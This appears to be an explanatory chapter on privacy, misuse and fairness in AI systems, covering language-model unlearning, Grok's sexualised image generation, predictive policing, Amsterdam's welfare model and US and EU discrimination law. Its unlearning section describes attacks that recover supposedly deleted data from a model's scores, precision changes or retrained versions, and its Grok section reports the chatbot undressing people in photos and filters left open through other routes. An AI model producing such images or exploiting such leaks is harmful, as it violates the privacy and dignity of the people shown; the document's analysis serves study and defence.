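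Training the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy reduced its performance. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every ordinary model in Google's Gemma family had memorised some. But VaultGemma answered only 11 per cent of trivia test questions correctly, against 40 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. They judge it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

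The gap in trivia arises because private training makes it hard to learn a fact that appears in few documents, whether it is the winner of an old prize or a patient's diagnosis. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links private training to a related problem, that models invent facts. Developers can avoid much of the loss in performance by using private training only when they fine-tune a finished model, but this leaves the original training text unprotected. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

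### Removing data after training

If a developer did not train a model privately and someone asks for her data to be removed, the remedy is machine unlearning. Exact unlearning means deleting the data and training a new model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the data, much as Liu and colleagues did with stereotyped sentences.

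A model adjusted to forget a fact may stop producing it but still store it. Users normally see only the token that a language model picks, not the scores it gave to the alternatives. Suppose a model used to complete a person's phone number and now refuses. If the correct digit still has the highest score among the ten digits at each position, anyone who can read the scores can recover the number. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these scores revealed private information that a model had supposedly forgotten. It also cites a 2025 finding that storing an unlearned model's parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, can restore some of the removed knowledge.

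Retraining from scratch avoids this problem but can expose the deleted data to an attacker who has both the old model and the retrained one. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the differences between the two models to extract deleted text, including from a simulated set of medical diagnoses. The attack is most realistic when a developer has published the old model's parameters and cannot recall the copies.

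A model's failure to answer a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the data has been deleted. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses more demanding checks, which try to recover the data through further training, different prompts and lower precision. A model that passes them all could still fail against an untried method, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds against every method.

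### Sexual images without consent

Generated images can violate people's privacy even when the developer handled their data perfectly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the results in public replies. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

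The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 images that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The centre counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and it did not determine who had consented, so the 3 million figure is not a count of abuse victims.

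Four safeguards apply at different points between the training data and the finished picture.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | A classifier removes sexual images before training | Explicit images and known illegal ones | Sexual images that a model composes from harmless ones |
| Prompt and output filters | The service blocks forbidden requests or finished pictures | Recognisable abuse on a service the company runs | Unfamiliar wording, and models that people run themselves |
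| Hash matching | Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of confirmed images | Copies of an image that someone has reported | Every new image |
| Provenance marks | The generator adds a watermark or a record of the picture's origin | False claims that a picture is real | The harm to the person shown, and pictures whose marks someone has removed |

Filtering the training data would have done little about Grok's bikini pictures, because photographs of people in swimwear are ordinary material. Thorough filtering is also hard. NIST, the American standards institute, notes in its guidance on synthetic content that the developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of images, tried to remove harmful content, but some child abuse material remained. Even if a filter removed all of it, a model could still combine what it learned from explicit pictures of adults with what it learned from pictures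 of clothed people.

Hash matching could have stopped people from reposting a reported image, but Grok was making about 190 new ones a minute. Provenance marks would have helped even less. Viewers already knew the pictures were synthetic because Grok's own account posted them, and the women in them were humiliated anyway.

Filters on prompts and outputs suit this case best, because xAI ran the service and could inspect every request. But they would not have been enough on their own. If the estimate of 3 million is right, a filter that stopped 95 per cent of those images would still have let 150,000 through. NIST also points out that consent is rarely visible in an image, so a filter has to use a proxy. The safest option is to block every sexualised edit of a recognisable person unless that person has given permission, though this would refuse some people who want such pictures of themselves.

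The European Union now requires something close to this. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), may not cover many of the bikini pictures.

A filter also has to cover every route to the model. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that other users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. X added further restrictions on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised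 Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

No company can filter the output of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 versions of open image models altered to produce deepfakes, most of them sexual. When one hosting site banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another. Pressure on the services that such tools depend on may work better. The largest site for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025 after a provider it relied on stopped serving it.

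### Harm to society

The abuse also affects people who have never appeared in such a picture. Ding and colleagues describe women and girls withdrawing from online life for fear of harassment, and schools in Australia and South Korea letting students remove their photographs from yearbooks. Because these losses affect public life as well as individuals, they are societal harms, as is the pollution of public information by false or synthetic material.

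Researchers have no agreed formal definition of harm to a society. The counterfactual definition of harm needs a person, a measure of how well off she is, and a default action. A society has no single measure of how well off it is, because its members disagree about what a healthy public debate looks like. The obvious baseline is the same society without the system, which nobody can observe. The harm may also appear only as cases accumulate. One fake photograph changes little, but a million may lead people to distrust real ones. Differential privacy is so precise partly because it avoids this problem by limiting the effect of each record but not the combined effect of all of them.

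Whether labels on synthetic pictures seem to work depends on what is measured. NIST reports research in which information about a picture's origin lowered trust in manipulated media. But when that information was incomplete or marked as false, people trusted even honest media less than they did with no information.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
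| Before labelling | 80 | 6 | 84 |
| After labelling | 72 | 3 | 79 |

Labels could halve belief in false posts even as readers make more mistakes overall. A claim to have reduced such a harm therefore means little unless the company states its measure and baseline, and says beforehand what result would count as failure. The share of pictures it labelled is not enough, because that figure doesn't measure the labels' effect on readers.

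European law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to society. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". That risk is unusually easy to define because the material is illegal and investigators can count it. Outsiders could therefore compare the rating with what happened. If a platform gave polluted information the same rating, outsiders would have no agreed count to use in challenging it.

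## Why do repairs that pass their tests fail in use?

A lender normally tests a repair on records of past loan applicants, but it can learn little from them about what will happen when the repaired model is in use. The model's decisions will change new applicants' finances and determine which records the lender has when it trains the next model. Loan officers may also follow the model for some applicants and overrule it for others.

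### What a loan does to the borrower

Demographic parity and equal opportunity usually bring more loans to a group that a lender used to refuse more often. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether those loans leave the group better off. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, a loan therefore changes the credit score by an average of

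Δ(ρ) = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is positive only when ρ is above two thirds. The change in a group's average credit score is

Δμ = Σ π(ρ) × τ(ρ) × Δ(ρ)

where π(ρ) is the share of the group with that chance of repaying, and τ(ρ) is the share of those people who get a loan.

The lender in the earlier example of separate thresholds also broke even on applicants with a two-thirds chance of repaying. In its group B, 20 of every 100 applicants had a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 25 had a 60 per cent chance and 55 had a 20 per cent chance. On average, a loan raises the credit scores of the first set by 52.5 points, and lowers those of the second by 15 points and the third by 105.

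| Rule | Loans per 100 people in B | Change in B's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 45 | +6.8 |
| Demographic parity, groups of equal size | 45 | +6.8 |
| Demographic parity, group A four times as large | 60 | −9.0 |

In group A, 60 of every 100 applicants had a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Under demographic parity, the lender must turn some of them away or lend to people in B who will probably default. Turning away good borrowers in A costs the lender more when A is larger. When A is four times as large as B, the most profitable option is to accept 60 per cent of both groups, including 15 of every 100 people in B who have only a 20 per cent chance of repaying. The risk that the rule will hurt a minority therefore grows as the minority gets smaller.

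Liu and colleagues found a similar result with the American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues had used. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, but Liu and colleagues also found settings in which equal opportunity does harm and demographic parity does good.

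The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that the bank correctly estimates everyone's chance of repaying. If the bank underestimates a group's chance of repaying, fairness rules help in more situations, because some of the extra loans go to people who were already likely to repay.

Effects over time can also favour fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compared lending policies that give different weights to fairness, judging each policy by the population it produces. On the same credit data, they found that a small weight on fairness could be worse for both the lender and borrowers than a larger one, because borrowers who repay come back as better customers. But they warn that a lender's gain does not prove that borrowers gained. If the lender's loss counts every refusal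 of a creditworthy person as an error, that loss can fall because fewer people are creditworthy.

### Records that depend on earlier decisions

Police find crimes where they patrol. If software sends patrols to wherever past patrols found the most crime, its decisions shape its data. Suppose a city has two districts and 1,000 patrols per round. A patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in the first district and 11 per cent in the second. The city starts by splitting the patrols equally between the districts, and then divides them in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round.

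| Round | Patrols in district 1 | Patrols in district 2 | Crimes found in 1 | Crimes found in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The data from the first round is accurate and places 52 per cent of crimes in district 2. After that, the software counts the effect of extra patrols as extra crime. By round 25 it attributes 92 per cent of crime to district 2. A test on the latest records would confirm this figure because the same patrols produced those records.

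Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that this also happens when the software keeps all its old records. Their model is an urn with one colour of ball for each district. Each day the city draws a ball to decide where to send an officer, puts it back, and adds another of that colour if the officer finds a crime. If two districts have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, nearly all the balls eventually have the second district's colour. If the rates are equal, the final proportions depend on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the software never detects that the districts have equal crime rates.

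The remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. If a district gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the city discards 90 per cent of the incidents found there, but only 10 per cent of those found in the other district. In round 25 of the example, this would leave about 8 incidents in district 1 and 9 in district 2, close to the true ratio.

Ensign and colleagues tested the remedy on PredPol, a commercial system for directing patrols, using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Given the estimated rates in two districts, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the one with more drug use. PredPol's predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at that figure, but with the filter they varied around it. Reports from residents reduced the problem but did not remove it.

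The filter has worked only in simulation, and it assumes that patrols detect crime equally well in every district. If officers stop people more readily in one district, the records remain distorted after filtering.

### New populations

A repair can also fail because the people being scored change. With cut-offs of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the same lender accepts 75 per cent of the creditworthy people in each group. Suppose it opens a branch in another city, where group A is the same, but only 10 of 100 people in B score 0.9, 20 score 0.6 and 70 score 0.2. The scores are still calibrated. The lender now accepts 21 of the 35 creditworthy people in B, or 60 per cent, which leaves a gap of 15 points between the groups even though nobody has changed the model.

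American census data shows how common this is. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that demographic parity changed unpredictably when researchers trained income models in one state and tested them in another. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on Californians and tested them in 11 other states. Two standard methods of equalising error rates missed the target in every state. A method designed to withstand differences between states came closest.

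In *Retiring Adult*, applying a model to later years affected its fairness less than applying it to other places. Models that satisfied demographic parity on data from 2014 still did so on data from 2015 to 2018. Those years included no pandemic or recession, so the result may not hold in more turbulent periods.

If developers know how much a population can change, they can calculate an upper limit on how much fairness will be lost. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives such limits and finds that they roughly hold for the census data. But a lender entering a new city would have to estimate the change before it had any customers there, so it would still need to measure the gap again after opening.

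### Fair parts and unfair wholes

People usually encounter several systems at once. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems that are each fair alone can be unfair together. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. An employer bids to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified women with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods, whose bids always beat the employer's, bids for one woman with probability 0.75, because she is a new mother, and for the other with probability 0.25. The employer wins only when the seller doesn't bid, so the mother sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the other woman with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

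The employer treated both women identically, and a seller of baby clothes may have a good reason to prefer mothers, so an audit of either company would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento propose that the website first choose an advertiser at random, then check whether that advertiser wants to reach this person. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, both women see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the space sometimes stays empty.

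Trying to restore parity can hide the problem. Suppose the employer reaches 60 per cent of qualified men and wants to reach the same share of qualified women, 40 per cent of whom are mothers. If the other seller outbids it for every mother, the employer can still meet its target by reaching all the other women. Its figures then show parity between the sexes, even though no mother has seen the job. The employer could not easily discover this, since recording who has children may be illegal.

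Repeated decisions can also break parity. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance of a loan, while half of group A is certain to get one and the other half has a 50 per cent chance, so both groups average 75 per cent. If everyone applies to two such lenders, 93.75 per cent of group B gets at least one loan, but only 87.5 per cent of group A does. Dwork and Ilvento regard this example as something of a technicality, because the second application brought individuals' chances closer together, and it is less worrying than the case of the mothers.

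### Judges and officials

The people who receive a score can undo a repair to it. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. After allowing for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. The unequal overrides that Albright found also happened in Kentucky, and an auditor who examined only the recommendations would have missed them.

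Experimental evidence supports this. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing it also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges and their predictions did not affect real defendants, so the experiment is better evidence that such a reaction is possible than of how large it is in court.

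Human discretion can also reduce a disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied four years of decisions about calls reporting possible child neglect or abuse. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers who answered the calls reduced it to 9 per cent, partly by considering circumstances that the algorithm left out.

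Requiring officials to follow the score would therefore help in some offices and do harm in others. It is more useful to measure disparities in both the scores and the final decisions, and to ask officials why they depart from the scores.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers were choosing by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken investigation harms the applicant even if they eventually get the money. The Netherlands had also just been through a scandal in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or migrants' children.

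According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, consulted outside experts and gave journalists the code.

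The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

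As with COMPAS, the last row suggests the opposite conclusion from the other rows. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

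To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. This almost closed the gap in needless investigations between Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, were at a greater disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports treats such trade-offs as unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorems support, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

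The city's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the developers to drop variables such as age but called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that a model reweighted for nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly.

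The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much, and a person made every final decision.

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others, so both original biases had reversed. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

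In the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of its performance conflict, and the published summaries do not explain why. The city's caution about bias is reasonable. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

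Nobody has established why the biases reversed. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The model was trained on a very different population from the one it was used on. This can explain why it flagged too many people, which a higher threshold would have helped to correct, but not why the errors moved from one group to another.

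In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The pilot's manager had wanted about another year to improve it. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

### What needs repairing

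Critics of technical remedies attribute these failures to a common cause, an overly narrow definition of the system. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that computer scientists draw the boundary of a system around the model and leave out the people and institutions that use it. They describe five "traps" that result from this.

| Trap | The mistake | An example |
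|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair | Testing bail scores but not judges' decisions |
| Portability | Moving a model to a setting it was not built for | Using Californian thresholds in other states |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness | Equalising one kind of error among welfare applicants |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour and values around it | Assuming that judges will weigh other evidence as before |
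| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is technical | Building a fraud model when welfare rules cause many of the errors |

On this view, repairs should target the institution. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had not applied. A council member thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person. Neither idea would have appeared in a comparison of Smart Check's error rates before and after reweighing.

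Defenders of Smart Check reply that stopping it did not stop discrimination. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always said that the old process discriminated.

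The reply is right that a flawed model may be an improvement, and rejecting every flawed model would leave existing flaws in place. But showing an improvement requires comparing the whole process, including the caseworkers, with and without the model, on similar applications at the same time. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the city could no longer make that comparison. Randomly assigning applications to the two procedures would have made it possible, although 1,600 applications might still have been too few. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

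## What legal and organisational obstacles do the remedies meet?

Amsterdam could reweight its training data by nationality only because it knew each applicant's nationality. Lenders and employers often lack such data, and some are not allowed to collect it. Regulation B, which implements the main American law against discrimination in lending, generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, although they must ask mortgage applicants. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, also cut what lenders must report about loans to small businesses. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders no longer have to report prices, reasons for refusals or detailed categories of race and ethnicity.

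A lender that has the data may still prefer not to analyse it, because the results could become evidence in a lawsuit. Regulation B lets lenders keep some self-tests confidential, but only those that produce new information, such as sending people to a branch to pose as borrowers. It does not protect an analysis of existing loan files.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

A common substitute is to estimate race from surname and address. Let *r* be a race, *s* a surname and *n* a neighbourhood:

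P(*r* | *s*, *n*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*n* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*n* | *r*′)

The sum runs over all races. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname has nothing to do with where they live. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.3 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.1 per cent of its white population. Someone there with that surname has a 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 75 per cent chance of being Black.

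The errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones, and the method misclassifies 20 people from each group.

| Approval rate | True | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40% | 44% | 28% |
| White applicants | 60% | 56% | 72% |
| Gap | 20 points | 12 points | 44 points |

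In the last column, the misplaced Black applicants live in richer, mostly white neighbourhoods, and 18 of the 20 got loans, compared with only 6 of the 20 misplaced white applicants. A lender that has only names and addresses can't tell which column matches its own figures. Estimates of race based on names and addresses are an even worse basis for treating individuals differently, since a quarter of the people given a 75 per cent chance of belonging to a group belong to another one.

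### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason, whatever the intention. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact in lending, subject to the business-necessity defence.

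Using a separate threshold for each group reduces the risk of a disparate impact claim but creates a risk of a disparate treatment claim. In the earlier example, the lender used a single threshold of 0.9 and gave loans to 60 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, which could support a claim of disparate impact. But if the lender lowers the threshold to 0.6 for group B alone, an applicant from A with a score of 0.6 can claim disparate treatment, because the lender would have accepted her if she had belonged to B. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

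A lender that changes the label, or picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, faces less legal risk because it applies one rule to everybody. The risk also depends on when changes are made. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial differences in the scores. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By that reasoning, developers should look for disparities before anyone has received a score.

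### The American position in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under several statutes.

| Decision | Statute | Can a discriminatory effect be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring (race, sex, religion, national origin) | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes, since a 1971 ruling |
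| Hiring (age) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, since a 2005 ruling |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, since a 2015 ruling |
| Credit of all kinds | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No, according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided |

The last row changed with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues from the wording of the statutes that the credit law does not allow disparate-impact claims. The employment laws forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, while the credit law bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex and does not mention effects. Opponents replied that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test and that regulators had used one for almost fifty years. The Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under one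 section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects either. The bureau answers that an exemption in that section would be pointless unless such claims were possible. Courts do not have to accept the bureau's reading, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a challenge filed in Massachusetts in October.

The bureau also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to take race into account, which may be unconstitutional. This is a strong objection to setting a separate threshold for each race, but a weak one to replacing a bad label, because a model trained on the new label treats two applicants with the same record alike. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of such pressure. They also said that borrowers do not compete for a fixed number of loans, but this does not hold when a lender has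 a fixed amount to lend.

The change that matters most for machine learning is the rule on proxies. The new rule still forbids a neutral criterion that someone designed or applied as a proxy in order to discriminate. But an algorithm can use a proxy for race that nobody intended, and under the CFPB's reading a borrower harmed by it has no claim. Lenders asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, and the bureau declined to say. They have a reason to continue, because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still recognise disparate impact. Federal enforcement has since shrunk further. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August.

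An order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", affects the remedies for representational harm. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and lists diversity, equity and inclusion among the ideologies that should not shape a model's answers. One of its examples is a real fault, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the order also criticises manipulating how models represent race or sex, and a developer could reasonably wonder whether that covers showing more women as doctors. The order applies only to government purchases and does not forbid companies to sell models that fail the two principles to other customers.

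States have moved in the other direction, though not steadily. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including discriminatory effects, but legislators postponed it the following year before it took effect. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Applicants there still have to prove discrimination.

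### Sensitive data in the European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can test for disparities by sex and age under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, use special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

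These conditions protect people whose records could expose them to discrimination, but they make some remedies hard to apply. Using separate thresholds for different groups requires knowing each person's group at every decision, long after the developer should have deleted the data. Deletion is also a problem if biases change after they are corrected. In Amsterdam, the biases reversed between the test and the pilot, and a developer in that position would have to collect the data again.

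The exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, extends it to other AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them. Including these organisations matters because an employer can find disparities among its own applicants that the developer never sees. The package also delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, so developers will have wider permission to look for bias well before they are required to.

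### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023 for alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. The court let his disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make the company their agent.

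In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim against Workday (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). To win, they would have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. Workday argued that the applicants, jobs and employers differed too much for one case. Lin replied that all the applicants raised the same question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. At this stage the applicants needed only plausible allegations, and the order does not find that the software discriminates.

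More than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split their claims into individual cases, and also opposed a request to let applicants sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, because each employer decides whether to switch those features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over contained no ages. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

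As the missing ages show, disparate impact is hard to prove from records that leave out the protected attribute. The plaintiffs could estimate ages from graduation dates, but this would introduce errors like those from surnames. Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. Most applications for any job fail, so rejections from both groups are to be expected. It would be more useful to check whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature was on than where it was off.

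### New York's impact ratio

New York City does not wait for applicants to sue. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race and each combination of the two:

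Impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

The city's rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants, and the table shows some of its categories.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
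| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue. Ratios for small groups are unreliable. Selecting one more Native American woman would have raised that group's ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the data, which is statistically sensible but means nobody has to report on the smallest groups.

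Missing data can matter more. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If 100 of them were Black men and the tool had selected only 10 of those men, the ratio for Black men would be 0.62 instead of 0.81.

When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Suppose four men score 0.95, 0.94, 0.30 and 0.20, and four women score 0.80, 0.79, 0.40 and 0.35. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews the two highest scorers would interview only men.

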